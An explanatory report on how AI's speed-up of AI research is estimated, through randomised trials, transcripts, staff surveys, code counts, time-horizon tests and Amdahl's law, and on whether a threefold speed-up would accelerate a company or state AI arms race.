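# Would an AI that triples the speed of AI research accelerate the arms race, and how are such speed-ups estimated?

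## What is being tripled, and what counts as an arms race

An AI arms race is a contest in which companies or states each try to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write much of the code at the leading AI companies and help to design and run experiments. If one such model made AI research three times as fast while still needing human researchers to work with it, would the race accelerate? The answer depends on what is meant by "three times as fast" and "accelerate the race", and people use both phrases loosely. The first can refer to how fast researchers work, how fast they invent new methods, or how fast the resulting AI systems improve. The second can mean that everyone in the race progresses faster, or that each of them becomes less cautious.

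### What goes into AI progress

A company that wants a better language model needs people, data and chips. It uses some of the chips for experiments, in which researchers try out ideas, often on small models, and others for the long training run of the model it plans to release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats labour, data, experiment computing, training computing and the computing that runs AI assistants as separate inputs. Experiments take a large share of the computing. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs.

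Labour and experiments produce better methods, which combine with data and computing power for training to produce a more capable model. AI assistance mostly affects the labour. A researcher who thinks three times as fast still has the same chips for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, concludes that computing power for experiments would probably remain a bottleneck even if labour became abundant. AI could ease this bottleneck somewhat, for instance by designing experiments better or running them at a smaller scale.

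Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of computing held fixed. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation it takes to reach an old level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training computation in 2026 than in 2019, or roughly 2.5 times less each year. Other estimates in their survey vary widely, from a yearly gain of 1.5 times for small models in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) to a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process.

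Researchers combine improvements in methods and chips into one measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains it as the extra computation a developer would have needed to match a model's performance had the methods never improved. If a company finds methods that reach last year's performance with a ninth of the computation, and also trains with three times as much computation, its effective compute grows 9 × 3 = 27 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2024, with slightly under two-thirds of the scaling due to physical computing and the rest to software.

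Effective compute has defects as a measure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that an innovation might cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of two and for a very large one by a factor of ten, so no single number describes its effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that such innovations can make efficiency gains seem to grow over time when only the size of the training runs has changed. Some of what looks like better software is therefore the result of using more computing power. Methods may also improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at reaching new ones, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two. *GATE* uses the concept anyway, partly because leading AI companies plan with it. It is good enough for comparing speeds, which is how this report uses it.

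### Three multipliers that share a name

When someone reports that AI speeds up research by some factor, the factor may be any of three quantities.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to think and work, without AI, to match what they now get done with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary on a model from the AI company Anthropic, explains that at an uplift of four, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have every employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included, without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pictures the researchers in a time warp, living through several days for each day that passes outside. Speeding up researchers this way is worth more than multiplying their number by the same factor, because three people seldom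 get three times as much done as one.

Even for a single worker, the speed-up depends on which work one counts. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who takes one hour to write a document and five hours to write a piece of code. AI cuts the time for each piece of code to one hour. The engineer still spends half of an eight-hour day on each activity, and now finishes four documents and four pieces of code. That output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer seems three times as productive. But the engineer's old daily output, four documents and 0.8 of a piece of code, would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.67 times. If documents and code are worth most in combination (METR takes the square root of their product), the value of a day's work has risen 2.24 times. Labour uplift here means this gain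 in value. The threefold figure overstates the gain because it includes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write when each piece took five hours.

Counting lines of code inflates estimates of the speed-up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates a labour uplift of about 2.5 from the same figure.

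The software multiplier is how many times faster software progress goes because of AI assistance. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call it the "AI R&D progress multiplier" in *Takeoff Forecast*. If a company improves its methods as much in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it, the multiplier is three. It excludes growth in computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that speeds up the coding part of research about a hundredfold, and guess that software progress would go only five times as fast because somebody must still choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

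The overall pace is how fast AI capabilities improve from software and added computing combined. This is the pace that rivals, customers and governments notice. Cotra recounts that METR judged it to have roughly doubled at Anthropic in the year to October 2026.

### The same factor in one imagined laboratory

Each year, before AI assistance, a hypothetical laboratory triples its training computing and makes its software nine times as efficient. Its effective compute therefore grows 27-fold a year, with software supplying two-thirds of the growth, counted in doublings. The table shows what happens when something triples, using Redwood Research's assumptions about how much software progress speeds up when researchers work faster. It also assumes that AI assistance brings no extra computing for experiments and that training computing still triples each year.

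| What triples | Labour uplift | Software multiplier | Overall pace | Time to make one old year's progress | Growth in effective compute over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 27-fold |
| Labour uplift | 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 months | about 170-fold |
| Software multiplier | 7.4 | 3 | 2.3 | 5.1 months | about 2,200-fold |
| Overall pace | 12.4 | 4 | 3 | 4 months | about 20,000-fold |

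The figures in the last column look so large because growth compounds. A laboratory at triple pace fits three years of progress into one, and three years of 27-fold growth come to 27 × 27 × 27. If its researchers instead work as if they were three times faster, the laboratory makes a little over a year and a half of progress in a year, which is still a large change but far smaller than tripling the overall pace. To triple the overall pace, the same researchers would need to work as if they were about twelve times faster.

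These are starting speeds, before good ideas become harder to find, and the inputs are open to dispute. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* assumes that software accounts for only two-fifths of progress, which is closer to the historical split above. With that share, a tripled software multiplier would raise the overall pace to 1.8, not 2.3. The paper's estimate for tripled labour is still about 1.6, with a range of 1.4 to 1.8, because it assumes that scarce computing wastes less of the researchers' extra speed. The two estimates of 1.6 rest on different guesses and match by coincidence.

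Specialists also mix up these quantities. Kwa estimated that Anthropic would reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubled pace of progress, at a labour uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research, using the same rule for combining labour with experiments, put the doubling at about 5.3. Kwa's estimate is for doubling the pace of software progress alone, while Redwood's is for doubling the overall pace.

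### What "weak AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Weak AGI, as the term applies to the threefold case, means an AI that can usefully do a wide range of research tasks but cannot yet replace human researchers. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* places a threefold speed-up at a stage that fits this definition well. At that stage, the AI works partly in close collaboration with people and partly alone on longer tasks, asking for help when it needs it.

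*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question opened in January 2020 on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses a similar phrase for a system that can pass a set of tests. These include passing for human in a chatbot competition, scoring at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learning to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate for the arrival of such a system was 17 October 2027. In a companion question, they expected about 33 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with a range of 9 to 135 months.

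Neither forecast is directly about a threefold speed-up, because an AI could explore every room of the game and be little use in a laboratory, or the reverse.

### Two ways to accelerate a race

An arms race can accelerate in two senses. Every competitor can move faster, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and regulators, safety researchers and everyone else have less calendar time to prepare. Competitors can also give up more safety to win, for example by cutting short the tests on a new model or releasing it despite a warning sign.

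Research can speed up without companies taking fewer precautions, and the reverse is also possible. If all the leading companies triple their pace and keep every precaution, the race is quicker but no more reckless. Two companies that are neck and neck may drop their precautions without any speed-up. The two are linked because a fixed delay for testing means losing more progress when progress is fast, but formal models of racing give different results for how strongly competitors respond to that loss. It is plausible that competitors would drop precautions because the winner keeps much of the benefit, while an accident with a very powerful system could harm everybody.

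It also matters whether the racers are companies or states. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and if one holds back, another may take the lead. Anthropic has given this as its reason for not stopping alone. Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. States, usually the United States and China, compete for military and economic power, and they have tools that companies lack. A government can restrict chip exports, pay for data centres or order a domestic company to stop. An AI that speeds up research starts out in one company, and that company's country gains an advantage only to the extent that foreign rivals cannot buy, copy or rebuild it. Two American companies could therefore race each other much harder while the gap between the United States and China barely changed.

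The first step in answering the question is to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers' work, by timing them, asking them, and testing how much of their work AI can do. The next is to convert that labour uplift into a software multiplier and an overall pace of progress, and to check the result against the record of new models. Progress over time then depends on whether the multiplier stays at three or grows as each AI helps to build a better successor. Estimating how far a leader pulls away from its rivals, and whether they would respond by taking more risks, requires this path of progress. The events of 2026, when companies and governments met a speed-up of this kind, offer a first check on the reasoning.

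## Timing and surveying the researchers

Labour uplift compares how much researchers get done with AI to how much they would have done without it. Only one of these can be observed in any given week, so the other has to be estimated. Trials base the estimate on similar tasks that people did without AI. Other methods use a language model's estimate, the researchers' own estimates, or records of how much code a company produced before it had AI. The results can differ several-fold, even for the same people.

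### Randomised trials

In principle, the most reliable method is to take AI away at random and measure how much longer the work takes. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tried this at Google with 96 software engineers and one complex programming task. Engineers with AI took about 21 percent less time, making them about 1.27 times as fast, though the margin of error was wide. A task set by experimenters may also differ from people's normal work.

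For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting one task into three would not count as higher productivity.

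The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. This would mean they had worked 1.25 times as fast as without AI, when they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

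Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made it hard for a model to help. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes, including flaws in their own experiment, and found evidence for five.

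The slowdown result is out of date because those models are several generations old, but the misjudgement is still relevant. People who had just done the work could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, even though they had predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they suggested a speed-up. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR does not trust either figure, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

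Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. With AI, the whole list takes 20 hours instead of 38, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will measure no speed-up.

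METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the reluctance worse. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several agents (AIs that carry out a job over many steps by themselves) at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates of the speed-up were probably too low. Most developers did submit most of their tasks, which limited the bias, but it affected the data on the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for estimating how fast AI companies can go.

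Researchers can get around the problem by letting everybody keep using AI and randomising which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design from November. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

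Nobody has a reason to drop out of such a trial, but it doesn't measure how much the older model helped. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, then Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made them only a fifth faster, the figure would be about 2.2. Making a script run faster is also the kind of work that suits AI best, because the goal is clear and the computer can score every attempt.

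### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents leave a written record of everything they do, which makes an easier method possible. In February 2026, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, who had used Anthropic's Claude Code during January. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result by hand. METR told it to count no time for failed attempts, abandoned work or setting up the agents. METR then divided the estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute stretch in which they typed at least one message. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another.

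The person with the highest factor had more than two main agents running on average on a typical active day, while most of the others averaged little more than one. Running several agents at once may be a real advantage that the earlier trials missed, since they timed one task at a time. But people with spare agents could also be giving them less important work.

METR treats the speed-up factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The language model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 made by staff, but most were longer. People tend to specialise, so they would do their own tasks faster than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

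The larger problem is that AI changes which tasks people do. METR's staff call something a "Cadillac task" if they do it only because AI has made it easy. One of them reviewed eight finished pieces of work and found that about half would not have existed without AI. These accounted for about 47 percent of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more extreme case. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but no company would have paid someone to spend four years on them, so a method that credits AI with saving four years of labour is counting work that nobody would have done without it.

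*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the order of METR's three figures for the engineer who writes documents and code (1.67, 2.24 and 3) holds more widely. The speed-up on the old tasks is a lower limit on the gain in value, because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI does well. The speed-up on today's tasks is an upper limit. Transcripts contain only today's tasks, and only those where people thought AI would help, so estimates based on them are high. The result depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing where AI helps them. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know where it helped them, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the order.

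Switching can also go unnoticed within a category of work. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11 percent of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for the tasks they bring to it by 80 percent. But someone who saves 80 percent of the time on a paragraph they ask Claude to translate may not save as much on all their translating. If people bring Claude only the easiest parts of their work, the economy could gain very little even though those parts get done five times as fast.

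The research group Epoch AI applied METR's method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three language models estimated how many hours each code change would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI totaled the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of these working days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work. The share was 2 percent a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 days. The rise since the end of 2025, from 1 percent of 578 days, is better evidence. Even so, on three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter, a contributor's output came to less than 12 hours of unaided work. Epoch AI, too, regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

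### Asking the staff

Surveys are quick, and they can cover parts of research that produce no code. Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 how AI had changed their work. On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and believed they were 50 percent more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier had been 28 percent and 20 percent. The company found some support for this in its records, since engineers had completed 67 percent more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code. But the staff also estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, so part of the 67 percent must be extra, lower-priority work. Some respondents spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

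By March 2026 the answers were much higher. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest model, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the Cadillac tasks. It still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about what the question meant. Redwood Research urged the company to define the quantity precisely and give its leaders' own estimates, and suggested that an outside party run the surveys.

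Even careful respondents find it hard to say what they would have done without AI. They would have picked other tasks, dropped some ideas earlier and asked colleagues for help, so imagining this week's tasks done by hand is not enough. People are also losing the experience they would need to answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. After a year or two of this, an engineer only vaguely remembers how long a job takes by hand.

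Answers also depend on what people have read. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, published in May, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, especially that developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points. The staff may be better informed than other people, or they may have overcorrected. After a preliminary look at respondents' published work, METR also found it plausible that the highest claims were exaggerated.

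Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the fourfold figure by the same factor gives a rough guess of about 2.7. It is only a rough guess because the Anthropic staff had far more practice with AI and far better models, and there is no reason to expect the error to stay in proportion as the gains grow.

Anthropic has also relied on a survey to decide whether a model was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that it fell short of a human researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to argue that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. In a review published in May 2026, METR objected that the sample was too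 small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were badly framed. It added that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, meaning answers that are about right on average. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply, about 6 percent of the sample, as a "no".

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also complained that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. Anthropic can have an interest in either low or high estimates, because a low estimate of what the model could do helped the argument that it was safe, while a high estimate of productivity helps to sell it.

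Giving outsiders better access would help, but readers may not see the evidence those outsiders examined. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

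### Counting code

Measuring code output doesn't require anyone to remember or imagine anything. At Anthropic, the number of lines each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and had increased eightfold by mid-2026. Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad the count. But human reviewers could not keep up with the new code, and code does little for research while it waits for review.

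Kwa tried to estimate how an eightfold rise in code would affect research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI has not helped with the other half. If value is the square root of the product of code and other work, as in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code, then eight times the code gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

This result depends very little on how well code can replace other work. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers will shift much of their time from coding to other work. To produce eight times the code in the few hours left for coding, they must have become about 23 times as fast at it. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of the week coding and need to be only about five times as fast to produce eight times the code. The labour uplift is about 2.75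 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

Kwa's adjustments for the quality of the code matter more:

| What Kwa assumes about the code | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | about 2.8 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The 1.83 figure is very uncertain. It comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. People may also write code that contributes little, because writing it has become fun. But if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast,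 the first figure in the table rises to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate of 2.5 covers only coding agents, and others at METR disagree with it.

Infobae reported that Anthropic gave a far higher figure in a securities filing in October 2026, which said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The square root of 45 is 6.7, but Kwa's formula is sensitive to its assumptions unless the increase is close to eightfold. At 45, the two cases above give labour uplifts of 3.7 and 12.2. The lower one requires people to code about 550 times as fast, and the higher one assumes that every line is as useful as a line from 2024. Both are hard to believe, so code counts are a weaker guide to labour uplift now than they were in the spring.

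### One week measured three ways

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Planning, meetings and interpreting results take 20 of those hours, with or without AI. Before AI, the researcher spent the other 20 hours writing five experiment scripts of 200 lines each, at four hours per script.

With AI, a script takes two hours. The researcher now spends 16 hours writing eight scripts and the remaining four hours building four dashboards for displaying results, each with 1,600 lines of code. A dashboard would have taken ten hours by hand, so the researcher had never built one before.

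| Method | Calculation | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on scripts | 4 hours by hand ÷ 2 hours with AI | 2 |
| Transcripts | (8 × 4 + 4 × 10) hours by hand ÷ 20 hours with AI | 3.6 |
| Lines of code | (8 × 200 + 4 × 1,600) lines ÷ 1,000 lines before AI | 8 |

All three calculations are correct, and each gives a figure larger than the labour uplift. Suppose a dashboard is worth half as much as a script. The week's code is then worth ten scripts instead of five, while the other half of the job has not changed. The researcher's total output has therefore risen by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, under the square-root rule. Taking the square root of the eightfold line count would give 2.8, twice the true figure, because four-fifths of the new lines are in the dashboards.

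## Testing how much of the research AI can do

Researchers can test the AI itself by giving it tasks from AI research, comparing its results with those of skilled people, and estimating how much of the work it could take over. This avoids having to guess what people would have done without AI. Researchers can repeat the test on every new model, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. But converting a test score into a speed-up requires assumptions about how the parts of research depend on one another.

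### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the best-known of these measures, is the length of the tasks that an AI completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then has the AI attempt the same tasks. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure.

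The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The 27 hours are the time a person new to the project would need, and the AI may finish much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need far less time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

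Long horizons are also hard to measure. In January 2026 METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Two months later, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Better measurements are expensive. To have two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

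METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of how long the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

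### Tasks from inside the companies

OpenAI has tested its agents on work that its researchers actually needed done. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it published estimates of how often its agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

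| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered even more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported, and 41 times as long as Google's data supported.

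Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task they put at three hours could take one of METR's newcomers a day or more. Real tasks are also messier than test tasks, and it is often less clear when they are finished. The companies' figures are the better guide to how much research AI can take over, because they come from the research itself. But they leave out a lot of the help that AI gives. An agent that needs one correction in a four-hour task has failed to finish alone, but it may have saved the researcher three hours.

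Anthropic's records look more favourable. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended problems that staff brought to it reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as a success if a Claude model judged that the agent had clearly done the job without correction. Staff chose which problems to bring, so the rate may not hold for all their open-ended work.

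### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which resembles a small research project. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

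These factors measure how much faster the code runs, and a researcher using Mythos Preview does not work 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the factors depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and would not carry over to real training runs. Comparing Claude with people is more useful than looking at the factors alone. A factor of four is two doublings and a factor of 52 is almost six, and later doublings are probably harder to achieve than early ones. On this kind of task, with a fixed goal and a score for every attempt, Claude is well ahead of a skilled researcher given a day.

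Claude has also done well on the larger AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents that designed all their experiments closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

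Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic looked through research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

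The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the test favoured the models. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 percent of those. At these rates, Mythos Preview would win half of all comparisons only if about two-thirds of researchers' decisions were as poor as those in the first set. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge also had to predict how each would have turned out. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is good evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but it does not show that they choose as well as researchers do.

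Other tests of judgment give mixed results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an experiment in which AI sometimes outdid human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

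Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate what share of its total research and development Claude had led under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude models may overrate Claude's contribution, and leading is a matter of degree. The rise is therefore more informative than the 26 percent figure, as long as the raters applied the same standard in both months.

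### From a share of the work to a speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts soon take up most of the time. By the same reasoning, if AI speeds up only some parts of research, the other parts will soon take up most of the time.

Suppose a project takes one unit of researchers' time without AI. AI makes a share f of that work s times as fast and does not affect the rest. The unaffected part still takes 1 − f, and the other part now takes f/s. The speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

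S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, and the speed-up S is about 1.8. Even if AI did that half instantly, S would only be 2.

For S to reach 3, the research has to take a third of its original time. If AI does its part instantly, it has to cover two-thirds of the work, because the rest still takes as long as before. If AI makes its part ten times as fast, it has to cover about 74 percent. If it makes its part only three times as fast, it has to cover all of the work.

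Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of the work the company does now, so it can't be used as f, which is a share of the time that the old work took before AI. If f were 26 percent, S would be only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, even if Claude did its part instantly, which is far short of a threefold labour uplift.

AI's share of the work can be very different from f in Amdahl's formula, which is the fraction of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 22 hours, including two spent directing the AI's coding. AI's share of the work is then 9 percent if one counts the researcher's hours, or 50 percent if one counts the hours the work would have taken by hand, but f is 0.5 either way. In practice, the researcher would also fill the spare 18 hours with other work,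 which would change both percentages. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one participant called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason.

The 26 percent also leaves out the help Claude gives with work led by people. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else twice as fast, S would be 1 / (0.74 / 2), or 2.7. But people have to supervise the work Claude leads, so even that part takes some of their time. The same 26 percent is therefore consistent with a speed-up well under 1.35 or one close to three.

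A large share of AI-written code can overstate the speed-up. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. If f, the automated share in Amdahl's law, is 0.8, coding could go up to five times as fast. One guess, from a post quoted on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value.

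### Can a company get around the slow parts?

Amdahl was writing about a fixed program, but a company can change what it works on. If AI makes experiments easy to set up, researchers can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard and picking one. Anthropic argues that this approach suits AI research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas come years apart. On this view, people could spend most of their time choosing directions, and each would steer much more work than before.

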